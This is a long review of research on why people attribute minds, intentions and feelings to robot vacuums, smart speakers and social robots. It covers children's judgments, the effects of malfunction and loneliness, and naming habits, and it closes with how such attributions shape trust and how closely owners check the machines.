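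The researchers also asked about accidents. Only 3 per cent of children said a Roomba that hurt someone's toe had done it on purpose, but 74 per cent said it could have chosen not to. When Alexa said something that made a person cry, 24 per cent thought it was deliberate and 79 per cent thought Alexa had a choice. From about age ten, children no longer leaned towards saying the machines had a choice. A child who believes a vacuum can choose not to hurt people has less reason to keep out of its way.

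Children's belief that the machines had minds fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, or about 1.1 points between ages 4 and 11. The number of types of device a child had used made no significant difference. This suggests that familiarity doesn't explain the decline, although the number of types is a poor measure of how much a child used them. Young children also tend to say "yes" to yes-or-no questions, which could exaggerate the effect of age.

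### Whether a voice or a body matters more

Adults gave a different ranking. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) reports an online experiment with 332 American parents, which Naggita and colleagues first published in 2022. Each parent watched a video of a young woman playing an animal guessing game with an Echo Dot, a Nao robot or a tablet, and imagined that she was their own child. After four wrong guesses, she either gave up calmly or swore at the device, shook it or slammed it down.

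| Average rating by the parents | Tablet | Nao robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.80 |
| Lifelike (1 to 5) | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.14 |
| Warm (1 to 7) | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.57 |

Parents rated the robot and the speaker about equally, with no statistically significant differences between them, and rated the tablet lower than both. Naggita and colleagues had expected the robot to come first, but adding a head, arms and gestures to a device that already talked made no measurable difference.

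The tablet also talked, playing the same game in a synthetic female voice with text and icons on its screen, so a voice alone wasn't enough to make a device seem humanlike. Perhaps people see a tablet as a screen with sound, while a speaker has only its voice. The devices also used different voices, and many parents would have known Alexa already, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

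In the children's results, Alexa matched Nao on having a mind, but Nao scored much higher on having feelings and being like a person. In the terms of Gray and colleagues' survey, speech may be enough for perceived agency, while a humanlike body may add to perceived experience. The parents' ratings don't test this, because "humanlike" and "lifelike" combine agency and experience.

The ratings also did not carry over into what parents said they would do. Parents said they would be much more likely to reprimand the child or take the device away after aggressive behaviour, but the type of device made no reliable difference. When explaining their worries, they mostly mentioned the child's impatience, loss of emotional control, rudeness or language.

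### More fluent voices

Since these studies, synthetic speech has become much more expressive. *EmojiVoice* (2025) compared a neutral reading voice for a robot helper with two livelier voices, and both livelier voices made a better social impression. But participants thought the neutral voice sounded tired, which may explain part of the difference.

A pleasant impression doesn't necessarily change how people behave. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a randomised comparison of a text chatbot with two spoken versions, one neutral and one engaging. The engaging voice seemed happier and more empathetic than the neutral one, but people did not necessarily respond in kind, nor were they necessarily more emotionally engaged when speaking than when typing. One possible reason is that people reading text can imagine whatever voice and personality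 suit them. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), citing what appears to be the same trial, notes that four weeks of voice or text made no significant difference to loneliness. It argues that researchers should measure how human a voice sounds separately from its effects on people.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) goes further, arguing that moving from text to speech suddenly increases risk because speech makes people perceive more of a person, even when they know the system is artificial. One study it cites, by Pradhan and colleagues, had seven participants and no text version, so it can't show what changes between text and speech. It does show that someone can perceive a person in a system they know is artificial, since the woman who called Alexa a "phantom friend" also said she knew it wasn't a real person. Similarly, in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025),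 users who were deeply attached to a companion chatbot still denied that it was sentient.

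## Why unpredictable and faulty machines seem to have a will

Most mornings, a driver starts the car without wondering what it wants, but when the engine won't start, the same driver may pat the dashboard and plead with it. The psychologist Nicholas Epley uses this example in an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, to show that people anthropomorphise the same object only some of the time. The car's design hasn't changed, so it can't explain the difference. Epley's explanation is that a breakdown makes people want to know what is going on, and treating the car as if it had a mind helps them work that out.

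Researchers have mostly tested this idea with questionnaires, written descriptions, videos and short laboratory sessions, and hardly at all with faulty machines in people's homes.

### The three-factor theory

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things determine how readily people anthropomorphise.

People attribute intentions to machines partly because knowledge about humans comes to mind easily. Everyone knows more about being human than about being anything else, so people draw on that knowledge when they reason about something unfamiliar. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, they do this more when a robot has a humanlike shape, a voice or gestures, or seems to belong to their own group. A smart speaker's voice and name probably work largely in this way.

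Another factor in whether people see a mind in a machine is effectance motivation, the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. It should be strongest when something behaves unexpectedly and people need to know what it will do next. The last factor is the wish for company, which Epley and colleagues called sociality motivation. If they are right, lonely people should see more of a mind in a gadget than others do.

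The philosopher David Hume similarly thought, in 1757, that people see thought and passion everywhere because they don't know what causes events and are anxious about their future. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) credits Hume with identifying these triggers but disagrees that the habit is universal. Waytz thinks people anthropomorphise only when something triggers it.

At least one of the three factors could explain almost any single result after the fact, so a convincing test has to change one factor and hold the others constant, which only some of the experiments do.

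### From a surprise to a motive

Suppose a robot vacuum has returned to its dock every evening for months. One evening it drives past the dock, and its battery runs out under the bed. The cause is a film of dust on the sensor it uses to find the dock.

Until then, the owner had no reason to think about how the vacuum gets home. Now they wonder why it didn't, because they want clean floors tomorrow. They can't see the dusty sensor and may not know that it exists, but they understand why a person might walk past their own front door. So they make sense of what happened in the same way, by saying that the vacuum "didn't want to go home."

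Waytz suggests three reasons why a motive might be a satisfying explanation here, and more than one could apply. First, a motive connects events that otherwise look unrelated, such as the missed dock, the turn into the bedroom and the stop under the bed. People may want such connections more when they feel powerless. In experiments by Whitson and Galinsky (2008), which Waytz describes, people who had just experienced a loss of control were more likely to see stable patterns in the stock market and objects in pictures of fuzzy dots. Second, knowing a motive helps people predict what someone will do next, at least if the motive is real. Third, people can always draw on their knowledge of themselves when they know little about the thing in front of them.

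People are more likely to explain an event by a mental cause when they are busy. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* cites experiments in which distracted adults tended to explain natural events by a purpose, such as the sun radiating in order to nurture life. Working out a mechanical cause takes effort, and an owner who finds the vacuum while putting children to bed may be too busy to make it.

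However, people often blame themselves for a fault. *Equipment malfunctions and attribution of causality* (2000) reports a telephone survey of 600 Florida residents about malfunctions in new equipment, in which 71 per cent blamed themselves and only 24 per cent blamed the machine. Someone who has just unpacked a device has good reason to suspect that they set it up wrongly. They have less reason to suspect this when a vacuum has worked for months, so the findings may not apply well to older machines. And many people who blame the machine will just think that it is badly made.

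### Crashing computers and erratic gadgets

The most thorough test of effectance motivation is a set of studies by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds. The more often a computer malfunctioned, the more its owner saw it as having a mind.

This study is the closest to everyday life, because people were judging machines they used themselves. But it can't show that the malfunctions came first, since someone who already thinks of their computer as wilful may remember its crashes better. Saying that a computer has a mind of its own can also just mean that it crashes a lot.

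The next three studies avoided the problem of memory because the researchers decided which machines were unpredictable. In all three, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that worked unpredictably than to ones that worked predictably. Some of this evidence is rather distant from living with a machine, because participants read descriptions of gadgets, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* notes.

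The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions that people use to think about other people's minds, particularly the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Epley concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The scans do suggest that participants weren't only speaking figuratively, but thinking about a mind is different from believing that one exists. Films of moving shapes also activate some of the regions involved in understanding minds, even though viewers don't usually believe that the shapes have feelings.

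Unpredictability may have had this effect because participants wanted to make sense of the erratic gadgets, as the theory holds, or because it made the gadgets look more human. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes how the second could happen: an unpredictable thing seems to act independently, as people do, which makes it easier to credit it with other human characteristics. In that case the gadget's behaviour would be a cue, much like a voice, and people could respond to it without any particular wish to understand the gadget.

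Another of the 2010 studies helps here. Participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to predict what it would do. The paid group anthropomorphised the robot more. Since the robot was no more erratic for them than for the others, its behaviour can't explain the difference, and the wish to predict it probably can. (The paid viewers may also have watched more closely and noticed more lifelike movements, so the result isn't conclusive.)

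Waytz describes a similar result with dogs. People who watched a video of two dogs anthropomorphised the one that moved less predictably more. Those who generally had a stronger desire for control anthropomorphised both. If this carries over to machines, two people in one home could see the same vacuum differently because one is more bothered by not knowing where it will go.

A fault is usually unwelcome as well as surprising, and its unwelcomeness may separately lead people to see intent. In experiments by Morewedge (2009), people played games for money with an unknown partner. They were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share. Similarly, an owner may be more likely to see intent in a vacuum's odd route if the vacuum breaks a vase than if it turns up a lost earring.

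### Losing control of a machine

Barrett and Johnson (2003) studied control more directly, in an experiment that Waytz also describes. Participants watched an electromagnet move marbles around and then described what they had seen. Those who operated the magnet rarely said that the marbles intended anything, while those who had no control over it were significantly more likely to do so.

People operating the magnet could both control and predict the marbles. Household machines often allow only one of these. A dishwasher that locks its door until the cycle ends is predictable but hard to interrupt, while a speaker playing songs in random order is unpredictable but easy to stop with a word. If machines seem wilful because people can't control them, a stop button within reach should make them seem less so. If they seem wilful because they are unpredictable, a message about what the machine will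 do next should help more than the button.

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, separated unpredictability from a different companion, which is failure. They thought that earlier research had relied too much on questionnaires and on things other than real robots, including a dog and a picture of a robot with some text. So they had people play a game with two robots made of LEGO, one with arms and a face and one without. Players gave spoken commands such as "turn left" to steer each robot past four coloured rectangles, each of which unlocked one shot at a target. A hidden experimenter operated the robots, which behaved in one of four ways:

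| | The robot ends up doing what the player said | The robot fails at some commands |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | It obeys every command | It always turns the wrong way for one particular command |
| **Unpredictable** | It makes errors at random, then says sorry and corrects them | It makes errors at random and doesn't correct them |

The unpredictable robots made errors on 30 per cent of commands. Players rated them as somewhat more humanlike than the predictable robots, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Whether the robot ended up doing what the player said made no measurable difference to these ratings. These results weakly support the idea that an erratic machine seems more wilful than a reliably broken one. The support is weak because the analysis included only 23 people, about six for each type of behaviour, and could easily have missed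 a real effect of failure.

Players' actions gave clearer results. With a predictable robot, they finished sooner, gave fewer commands and paused longer between them. After each round, the robot also asked for help with "calibration", in which players said whether two tones were the same. The tones always differed, and the task continued until the player said they matched. Players kept going longer with a predictable robot. Mubin and Bartneck interpreted the longer pauses and extra help as patience.

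Players gave their next command sooner after an unpredictable robot made a mistake than after a predictable one did. This could mean they had less patience with the robots that seemed slightly more human, in which case people won't necessarily treat a machine more gently because it seems to have a mind. It could also be good supervision, since someone overseeing a machine may need to respond quickly to its mistakes. However, the comparison rests on about a dozen people, and the task required them to watch the robot the whole time, whereas a vacuum's owner might be at work while it runs.

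Some players whose robot always failed at one command eventually stopped using that command. Mubin and Bartneck compared this to household appliances, where people abandon a feature that doesn't work and carry on using the rest. (Whether they tell the manufacturer is another matter.)

### Loneliness and the kind of mind people see

The wish for company may also lead people to see machines as humanlike. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) found that people who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire were more likely to attribute human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, an alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get out of bed to turn it off. In two further studies, they made people feel lonely, for example with film clips. Those participants were more likely to describe animals as sympathetic and considerate, or to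 believe in ghosts, angels or God.

The experiments that made people feel lonely measured the effect on their views of animals and the supernatural. For gadgets, the evidence was only a correlation between loneliness and anthropomorphism. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports a direct replication of that correlation with 178 people. It also reports that people anthropomorphised less after being reminded of a close, supportive relationship, which is better evidence that the need for connection plays a causal part.

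Evidence from real devices at home is less clear. Tang and colleagues' participants lived alone but saw their smart speakers mainly as tools. This is weak evidence against the theory, because people who live alone aren't necessarily lonely and the study had no comparison group.

People may also think about different parts of a mind depending on whether they want company or want to predict behavior. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, tested this with countries instead of machines. They asked Americans to imagine working for a government agency that wanted either to predict a country's next actions or to form an alliance with it. In one experiment, 224 people divided an imaginary $100 million between task forces studying the country's capacity to plan and act on purpose and task forces studying its feelings. The prediction group gave $65.6 million to studying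 planning and purpose, while the alliance group gave $59.5 million.

People who wanted to predict something focused on its agency, while wanting an alliance with it shifted their attention somewhat towards its capacity for experience. In a further experiment, 306 people answered questions about China, and the pattern was the same. People seeking an alliance also thought that China deserved more moral concern if a conflict broke out. Those trying to predict it were slightly readier to blame and punish it, but that difference could have been due to chance.

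By analogy, an owner puzzled by a vacuum's route might wonder what it is trying to do, while one who wants company from a speaker might wonder how it feels. But countries, unlike appliances, contain people who plan and feel. Waytz and Young also measured which capacities people thought were worth considering, not which ones they believed the country had. They note that in earlier research, people who attributed more agency to something tended to attribute more experience to it too. So an owner who thinks a faulty vacuum is planning something may well come to think it is annoyed.

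### Feeling that one understands a machine

People may anthropomorphise things in order to understand them. Waytz and colleagues tested whether doing so makes people feel they understand better. They showed people short films of a set of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. Each person wrote about two of them in human terms and the other two objectively, and after each piece rated how well they understood the thing and could predict it. They gave higher ratings after writing in human terms.

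This finding matters most for oversight. The researchers told people which style to use, so the writing probably caused the feeling of understanding. But they measured only that feeling, not whether anyone's predictions were right. Three years later, Waytz acknowledged that it was unclear whether anthropomorphism gives people real mastery or only an illusion of control. He asked whether someone would be more likely to beat a chess computer if they thought of it as a person.

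Whether attributing a goal to a machine helps people predict its behavior probably depends on the machine. It works well for a chess computer or a mapping vacuum, but badly for an early Roomba. An owner could feel equally sure of their predictions about both vacuums and be right only about the mapping one.

Research on voice assistants has a similar limitation. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* treats effectance motivation as satisfied when users feel competent to use their assistant. Feeling competent may encourage users to try more features, but they can still be wrong about when the assistant will fail.

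A false sense of understanding could do harm if it stops the owner of a faulty machine from looking for the cause. An owner who feels that "it didn't want to go home" explains the missed dock has less reason to turn the vacuum over and check the sensor. This is an inference from Waytz and colleagues' result, since they didn't give anyone a fault to find. Surprise may also help, because it draws attention to a machine that the owner would otherwise ignore.

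The explanation could also change how the owner sees the next failure. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people expect its trends to continue, and suggests that behaviour looks patterned when people see intentions behind it. If an owner decides that the vacuum is stubborn, a second failure to dock will seem typical of it. By the fifth, the household may expect the failure and carry the vacuum to its dock every evening instead of cleaning the dust off its sensor.

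Some mental explanations would help the owner find the fault, just as asking which thermostat was mistaken helped McCarthy search for his stuck valve. "It couldn't find the dock" also treats the vacuum as having a goal, but it naturally leads the owner to ask how the vacuum finds the dock on other evenings, and then to check the sensor.

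## What owners mean when they say a machine wants something

A robot vacuum is cleaning a bedroom when someone shuts the door. It bumps against the door, turns away and comes back, and its owner says, "It wants to get out." The owner could mean at least four things:

| Meaning | What the owner has in mind | What the owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | The robot has a desire and may be unhappy in there | Open the door to make it feel better |
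| Useful shorthand | The robot will keep coming back to the door until someone opens it | Open the door so that it can clean the hall |
| Shared pretence | The robot is a character, and the whole family is playing along | Call "Hold on, I'm coming!" and open the door |
| Joke | Vacuum cleaners don't want things, which is why the remark is funny | Laugh and carry on |

Three of these owners open the door, so watching them wouldn't show what they believe. The meanings also overlap. A joke that a family repeats every evening becomes a pretence, and shorthand about a mapping vacuum may fairly describe what the robot is doing.

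Owners sometimes speak to a machine without meaning anything in particular. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) includes one owner's account of telling off his Roomba and his Scooba, a mopping robot, when they nearly collided in the kitchen. He was surprised to find himself treating them as if they could understand him.

### Playing along with a machine

People talk to robots while knowing that the robots are machines. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, explain this by comparing robots with puppets. Someone who chats with Kermit the Frog sees a piece of cloth, recognises it as a puppet of a frog, and imagines a frog who can talk. They can answer the frog and then ask how the puppet's mouth works, without confusion.

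Clark and Fischer think people see a social robot (one built to interact with people) in three ways. An owner can see Sony's robot dog AIBO as a machine, as a model of a dog, and as the imaginary dog that the model represents. "He likes his ball" is about the imaginary dog, while "he needs charging" is about the machine. In an online forum for AIBO owners, some people called the robot a pal or a family member, but 75 per cent of the posts also used words such as "battery", "computer" or "toy".

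People can switch between these views quickly. Clark and Fischer describe a robot that served water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One woman raised her glass and replied "Cheers", then started talking to her friends in Danish while still smiling at the robot. Switching to Danish would have been rude if a person had just spoken to her in English.

Not everyone plays along when a robot greets them. In studies that Clark and Fischer cite, 97 per cent of children and teenagers returned a humanoid robot's greeting and handshake, 78 per cent of people in a concert hall lobby returned a serving robot's greeting, and only 40 per cent of people in a laboratory returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting. This variation is hard to reconcile with Nass's view that everyone automatically responds socially to machines.

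Another of Clark and Fischer's examples is less convincing. Ninety people aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said it had feelings, and 89 per cent said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in one question and the machine in the other. But a dog has feelings and people sell dogs, so these answers don't show that anyone was pretending. Some participants may have been unsure what Robovie was, since 38 per cent wouldn't say whether it was a living being.

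### Objections to the pretence account

*People treat social robots as real social agents* (Eng, Chi and Gray, 2023) argues that knowing a robot is only a depiction matters very little once someone is face to face with it. Visitors to a haunted house know the werewolf is an actor, but they still scream when he chases them. The paper also cites an experiment in which people had to switch off a robotic cat after hearing that this would erase its memories and personality. When the cat pleaded with them, some answered with remarks such as "No! I really have to do it now, I'm sorry!"

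Clark and Fischer (2023) reply in *On depicting social agents* that a fictional character can produce real emotions. Clark sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films, though he knows they can't hear him. Apologising to the cat could be the same kind of reaction, so the experiment fits both accounts.

We would learn more from what people do when acting on the feeling is inconvenient. Theatre audiences gasp when Hamlet stabs Polonius, but they don't call an ambulance. Similarly, an owner who says "poor thing" about a vacuum trapped under the bed and then finishes dinner probably doesn't believe it is suffering.

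Another objection, from Petersen and Almor, matters more for vacuums. They pointed out that drivers plead with and scold cars that won't start, although a car doesn't depict anybody. Clark and Fischer answered that this isn't a social interaction, because the car just sits there and doesn't communicate with the driver. That answer defends their theory of social robots, but it also means the theory doesn't cover most of what people say to a vacuum.

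Smart speakers fit the theory well, and Clark and Fischer include Alexa among their examples. Its makers have written a character for owners to recognise. A plain vacuum has no such character, so an owner who wants to pretend has to invent one, as children readily do. Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, describe Swiss children who pretended that a Roomba was a shark and the sofa was a boat where they were safe.

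### Why measures of mind attribution disagree

Researchers often ask people to rate how much of a mind something has. Clark and Fischer doubt that these ratings show what people believe. In Epley and colleagues' study of loneliness and gadgets, people rated how far devices such as Clocky, the runaway alarm clock, had "free will" or "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer argue that people could only answer such questions metaphorically, and would have said no if asked whether a gadget literally had a mind.

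In *It feels, therefore it is*, Koban and Banks (2024) reanalysed six studies with 967 participants. All of the participants had watched or met the same talking humanoid robot, which a hidden person controlled. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the robot had each of 20 capacities, and answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind".

In five of the studies, between 38 and 56 per cent said yes. This suggests that Clark and Fischer are too confident that people would deny it, at least for a robot that talks and has a face. But the question didn't include the word "literally", so some who said yes may have been speaking loosely.

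The ratings and the yes-or-no answers didn't line up in an obvious way. Koban and Banks compared three groups of capacities:

| Capacities | Average rating across the six studies | Change in the odds of saying "yes, it has a mind" for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with its surroundings, such as moving on its own | 4.6 to 5.5 | Multiplied by 1.40 |
| Feeling, such as being happy | 2.6 to 3.7 | Multiplied by 1.76 |
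| Social and moral judgment, such as telling right from wrong | 3.7 to 4.6 | No reliable change |

People rated the robot lowest on feeling, yet these ratings best predicted who would say it had a mind. For someone with an even chance of saying yes, one more point for feeling would raise the chance to about 64 per cent. The analysis can't show whether people decided the robot had a mind because it seemed to feel, or decided it had a mind first and then raised their ratings for feeling to match.

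If people think about vacuums in the same way, asking owners whether a vacuum has a mind would mostly show whether they think it has feelings. An owner could truthfully say no and still expect the robot to plan its route or remember where it got stuck. Those expectations about agency, rather than beliefs about feelings, affect how well the owner can predict what the robot will do.

The InStance test, named after Dennett's intentional stance, doesn't use the word "mind". People look at pictures of a humanoid robot doing something ambiguous, then choose between a mental explanation and a mechanical one. For a vacuum, the choice might be between "it wanted to get out" and "its bumper hit the door". Koban and Banks cite three studies by Marchesi and colleagues in which many people chose mental explanations. But a person might choose a mental explanation because it is a handy summary, so the test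 doesn't show whether they believe it literally.

Researchers can also observe how people behave or how their bodies react. In one experiment that Clark and Fischer describe, adults watched a video of a man either stroking a small robot dinosaur or punching and choking it. Those who saw the violent version were more physiologically aroused and said they felt more pity for the robot. Their pity was probably real, but it doesn't show that they thought the robot could suffer, since people also feel real sadness at films they know are fiction.

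One owner could therefore give different results on different measures. She might rate her vacuum at 1 for feelings and say it has no mind, but choose "it wanted to get out" as the better explanation and apologise when she trips over it. She hasn't contradicted herself, because each measure concerns something different.

### Names, personalities and forum posts

Sung and colleagues studied people who were fond of their vacuums. They collected 760 messages from an online Roomba forum and found some sign of closeness to the robot in 188. They then interviewed 30 owners by phone or email, chosen because their posts had shown a strong attachment.

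Twenty-one of the 30 owners had named their Roombas, and 16 spoke of the robot as male, though most of them also used "it". Eighteen felt that the robot had intentions, feelings or unique characteristics. When the researchers asked who lived in the household, three people listed the Roomba, with its name and age.

People can name a vacuum without believing that it has a mind. Some owners needed a name because the family often talked about the robot, or because they owned more than one. In one home, the father called it Fred and the children called it R2D2, after the *Star Wars* robot. The mother used whichever name the person she was talking to preferred, which suggests that the name was partly a way of joining in. A woman who hadn't named hers called it "my BABY" and a sweetie.

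Knowing how the machines worked didn't stop people from seeing personalities in them. One man with two Roombas and a Scooba said that one Roomba was "more crazy" and that the other "knows what he's doing", though he also said that they had the same or similar software and so shouldn't differ much. He may have been using "crazy" as shorthand for a real difference in behavior, since wear, dust and room layout can all change a robot's path.

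Another household hesitated to exchange a Roomba called Spot under a replacement scheme. Their reluctance shows attachment to that particular robot, since a working replacement should have cleaned just as well. It doesn't show that they believed Spot had a mind, because people are also reluctant to exchange wedding rings and old mugs.

A comparison of three online forums suggests that such talk is less common among Roomba owners in general. Researchers took 250 posts from each forum and split them into passages. They then counted the passages that treated the device as alive, gave it a name, feelings or intentions, or described it with a lifelike metaphor:

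| Topic of the passage | iPad | Roomba | AIBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical matters | 2.0% | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| How people use the device | 1.2% | 17.2% | 94.7% |
| How people feel about it | 7.3% | 23.5% | 65.2% |
| All topics | 2.2% | 11.7% | 56.6% |

Although the Roomba and AIBO both move by themselves, the way people wrote about the Roomba was closer to the way they wrote about the iPad than the way they wrote about AIBO. Roomba owners mostly discussed technical problems, which may have given them little reason to mention affection. But this can't explain the whole difference, because AIBO owners used far more lifelike language even about technical matters. The 23.5 per cent figure for feelings about the Roomba is unreliable because it represents only about four of 17 passages.

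Counting words can also mislead. The researchers included a remark that the Roomba "sings its victory song" when it docks, which the person who wrote it surely didn't mean literally. They also acknowledged that talk of AIBO's "ears" might refer only to the shape of its parts. The figures measure how people write, and probably overstate how many believe their device has a mind.

Naming was rarer still in the Swiss homes. Fink and colleagues gave Roombas to nine households, and only one woman named hers. She called it Elvis, apparently for fun. These households were interested in trying a robot vacuum but hadn't bought one, while Sung and colleagues had looked for enthusiasts. *The ‘fluidity’ of beings portrayed through human-robot interaction* (Gorea, 2014) found a similar range among Roomba owners, from people with a strong emotional connection to people who wanted none.

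### What fades and what lasts

Fink and colleagues visited the nine households five times, starting just before the Roomba arrived and ending about six months later. Thirty people lived in these homes, half of them children. When the robot first started moving, people talked to it as well as about it. Although the robot couldn't hear, one person said to it, "But go over there then, there are still some crumbs!" Younger children collected crumbs and put them in its path.

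Most households were still fascinated after two weeks. By two months, most were using the Roomba less and describing it as "just another cleaning tool". At the end, three households used it regularly, four used it occasionally, and two had stopped. Among 15 people, the average rating of its intelligence fell from 4.2 out of 7 at two weeks to 3.3 at six months, although the changes over the study could have been due to chance. Fink and colleagues also asked about emotional attachment, but they discarded the answers because the two interviewers had explained the term differently.

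They concluded that people stop anthropomorphising a vacuum once it is familiar. But people may also have talked to it less because they saw it less. Two of the three households that kept using it regularly ran it in the morning as they left home. One of Sung and colleagues' interviewees, who lived alone, felt closer to his Roomba than to his Scooba because the Scooba worked in rooms where he spent little time. If talking to a vacuum depends on being in the same room, someone who works from home might keep doing it for years.

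A 71-year-old woman in the Swiss study, who lived with a dog and two tortoises, didn't fit the general pattern. She talked to the Roomba, compared it with her dog and said she felt attached to it. Before going on holiday, she phoned the researchers because she was worried that it would lack attention, and asked whether she should lend it to a neighbour. The call took some effort, so it is better evidence of belief than a passing remark, though she may also have been worried about leaving a borrowed machine unused. She later used the Roomba little or not at all, but still wanted to keep it because she liked it.

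Smart speakers also become routine, though some of Pradhan and colleagues' participants grew warmer towards Alexa over time. Even the person in Tang and colleagues' study who liked saying hello to the speaker saw it mainly as a tool. People can keep greeting a device out of habit, whatever they believe about it.

Some owners still use names and affectionate phrases years after buying a Roomba. The owners in Sung and colleagues' study had owned one for ten months on average, and one had bought her first about five years earlier. The researchers interviewed each person only once, and people who had lost interest in their Roombas had probably left the forum, so the study doesn't show how many owners stop talking this way.

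These owners also tolerated flaws. They hoped the robot would be reliable but didn't expect it to work perfectly, and many cleaned its brushes and motors to prevent trouble. The woman who had owned Roombas for about five years kept buying replacements, though the early ones didn't last long. Seeing feelings in a machine may make people more forgiving. Eng and colleagues cite a study at a hotel staffed by robots, where guests forgave failures more readily when the robots seemed better able to feel. But Roomba enthusiasts may also have been tolerant because they hated vacuuming and the robot did it for them.

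None of these studies followed a household from one machine to its replacement, so they can't show whether a habit of seeing intentions carries over to a new device. The household that was reluctant to give up Spot seems to have been attached to that particular robot, and the man with both a Roomba and a Scooba felt closer to the Roomba. Fink and colleagues found that living with a Roomba didn't seem to change what people thought of robots in general.

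Expectations about what a machine does may carry over more easily. One of the Swiss families had already used a robot lawnmower, and when the children first saw the Roomba, they thought it would cut the carpet's "hair".

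## How attributed intentions change trust and watchfulness

An owner who thinks that a robot vacuum knows its way around the house has less reason to check under the table when it finishes. Whether that is a mistake depends on how well the vacuum cleans. Researchers have studied trust in machines for decades, but mostly with flight and driving simulators and laboratory robots. The experiment closest to home life took place in a university's research house, where people met a robot they did not own, and only once.

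### Trusting a machine to the right degree

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose out. Trust in this sense is different from reliance, which is a behavior. An owner may distrust a robot vacuum but run it every day because they hate vacuuming, or trust it but leave it in the cupboard because clearing the floor takes too long.

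Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what it can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it for things it can't do, and people who trust it too little give up useful help. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of excessive trust. The crew didn't step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

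Well-calibrated trust also varies by task and changes with conditions. The owner of a mapping vacuum might rightly trust it on open floor but not near a fringed rug, and trust it less just after moving the sofa. An owner who sees the vacuum as a character who is good or bad at its job could miss these distinctions, because they would be judging the character instead of how well the machine handles each task.

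Trust between people depends on good will as well as competence. We want a babysitter who can look after children and cares what happens to them. A machine has only the purpose its designers gave it, but Lee and See note that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines, particularly ones that talk.

Competence and good will don't always go together. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) gives the example of a military robot built to kill, which should seem more lethal and more sinister if it appears able to think and plan.

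### From seeing intentions to checking less

Seeing intentions in a machine could lead an owner to check it less in at least two ways.

An owner may credit a machine with agency by thinking "it knows what it is doing". If a robot vacuum leaves the hall half cleaned, an owner who thinks it has a plan may assume it will come back. This is often correct for a vacuum that maps the house, but not for an early Roomba, which doesn't.

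An owner may also trust a machine because they think "it means well". They believe it is on their side and would tell them if something went wrong, even if they don't think it is skilled. *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* gives some evidence for this. The researchers told people that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or none, though everyone used the same system. People who perceived a caring motive rated the system as more trustworthy and also as better at its job. The second result is more worrying, because good motives wouldn't make the system more competent.

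People may also trust a machine for longer if they believe it means well. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on understanding a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliability. If the same is true of machines, a smart speaker that seems to care about its owner could make many mistakes before the owner starts checking its answers.

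Some attributed intentions would make people watch a machine more closely. An owner who says the vacuum "has it in for the cat" will probably stay in the room while it runs, even if the remark is mostly a joke.

### When checking less makes sense

Suppose a vacuum makes N cleaning runs a year and misses a room on a share e of them. Its owner checks a share c of the runs, picked at random, and has a chance d of noticing a missed room when checking. The expected number of errors that the owner doesn't notice is:

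N × e × (1 − c × d)

A hypothetical vacuum that runs 200 times a year and misses a room on 2 per cent of runs makes four errors a year. If d, the chance that a check catches an error, is 0.8, an owner who checks half the runs fails to notice 2.4 of these errors on average, and one who checks a tenth fails to notice 3.68.

That increase isn't necessarily a mistake, because checking takes time. If the time for a check is worth k and catching an error avoids a loss of L, each check saves e × d × L on average. A check is worth making when this is more than k, or when e is greater than k/(L × d).

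Suppose a check means looking at the cleaning map in an app for half a minute. In one home, a missed room is a minor nuisance, equivalent to five minutes of the owner's time. In another, someone has a severe dust allergy, and a missed room costs the equivalent of an hour. Both owners cut their checking from half the runs to a tenth:

| | Minor nuisance (L = 5 minutes) | Dust allergy (L = 60 minutes) |
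|---|---|---|
| Error rate above which checking pays | 12.5% | About 1% |
| Time saved by making 80 fewer checks | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Cost of 1.28 more unnoticed errors | About 6 minutes | About 77 minutes |

The first owner is sensible, and with an error rate of 2 per cent could even stop checking altogether. The second is complacent, which means checking an automated system less than the frequency and seriousness of its errors warrant. How often each owner checks is not enough to tell the two apart.

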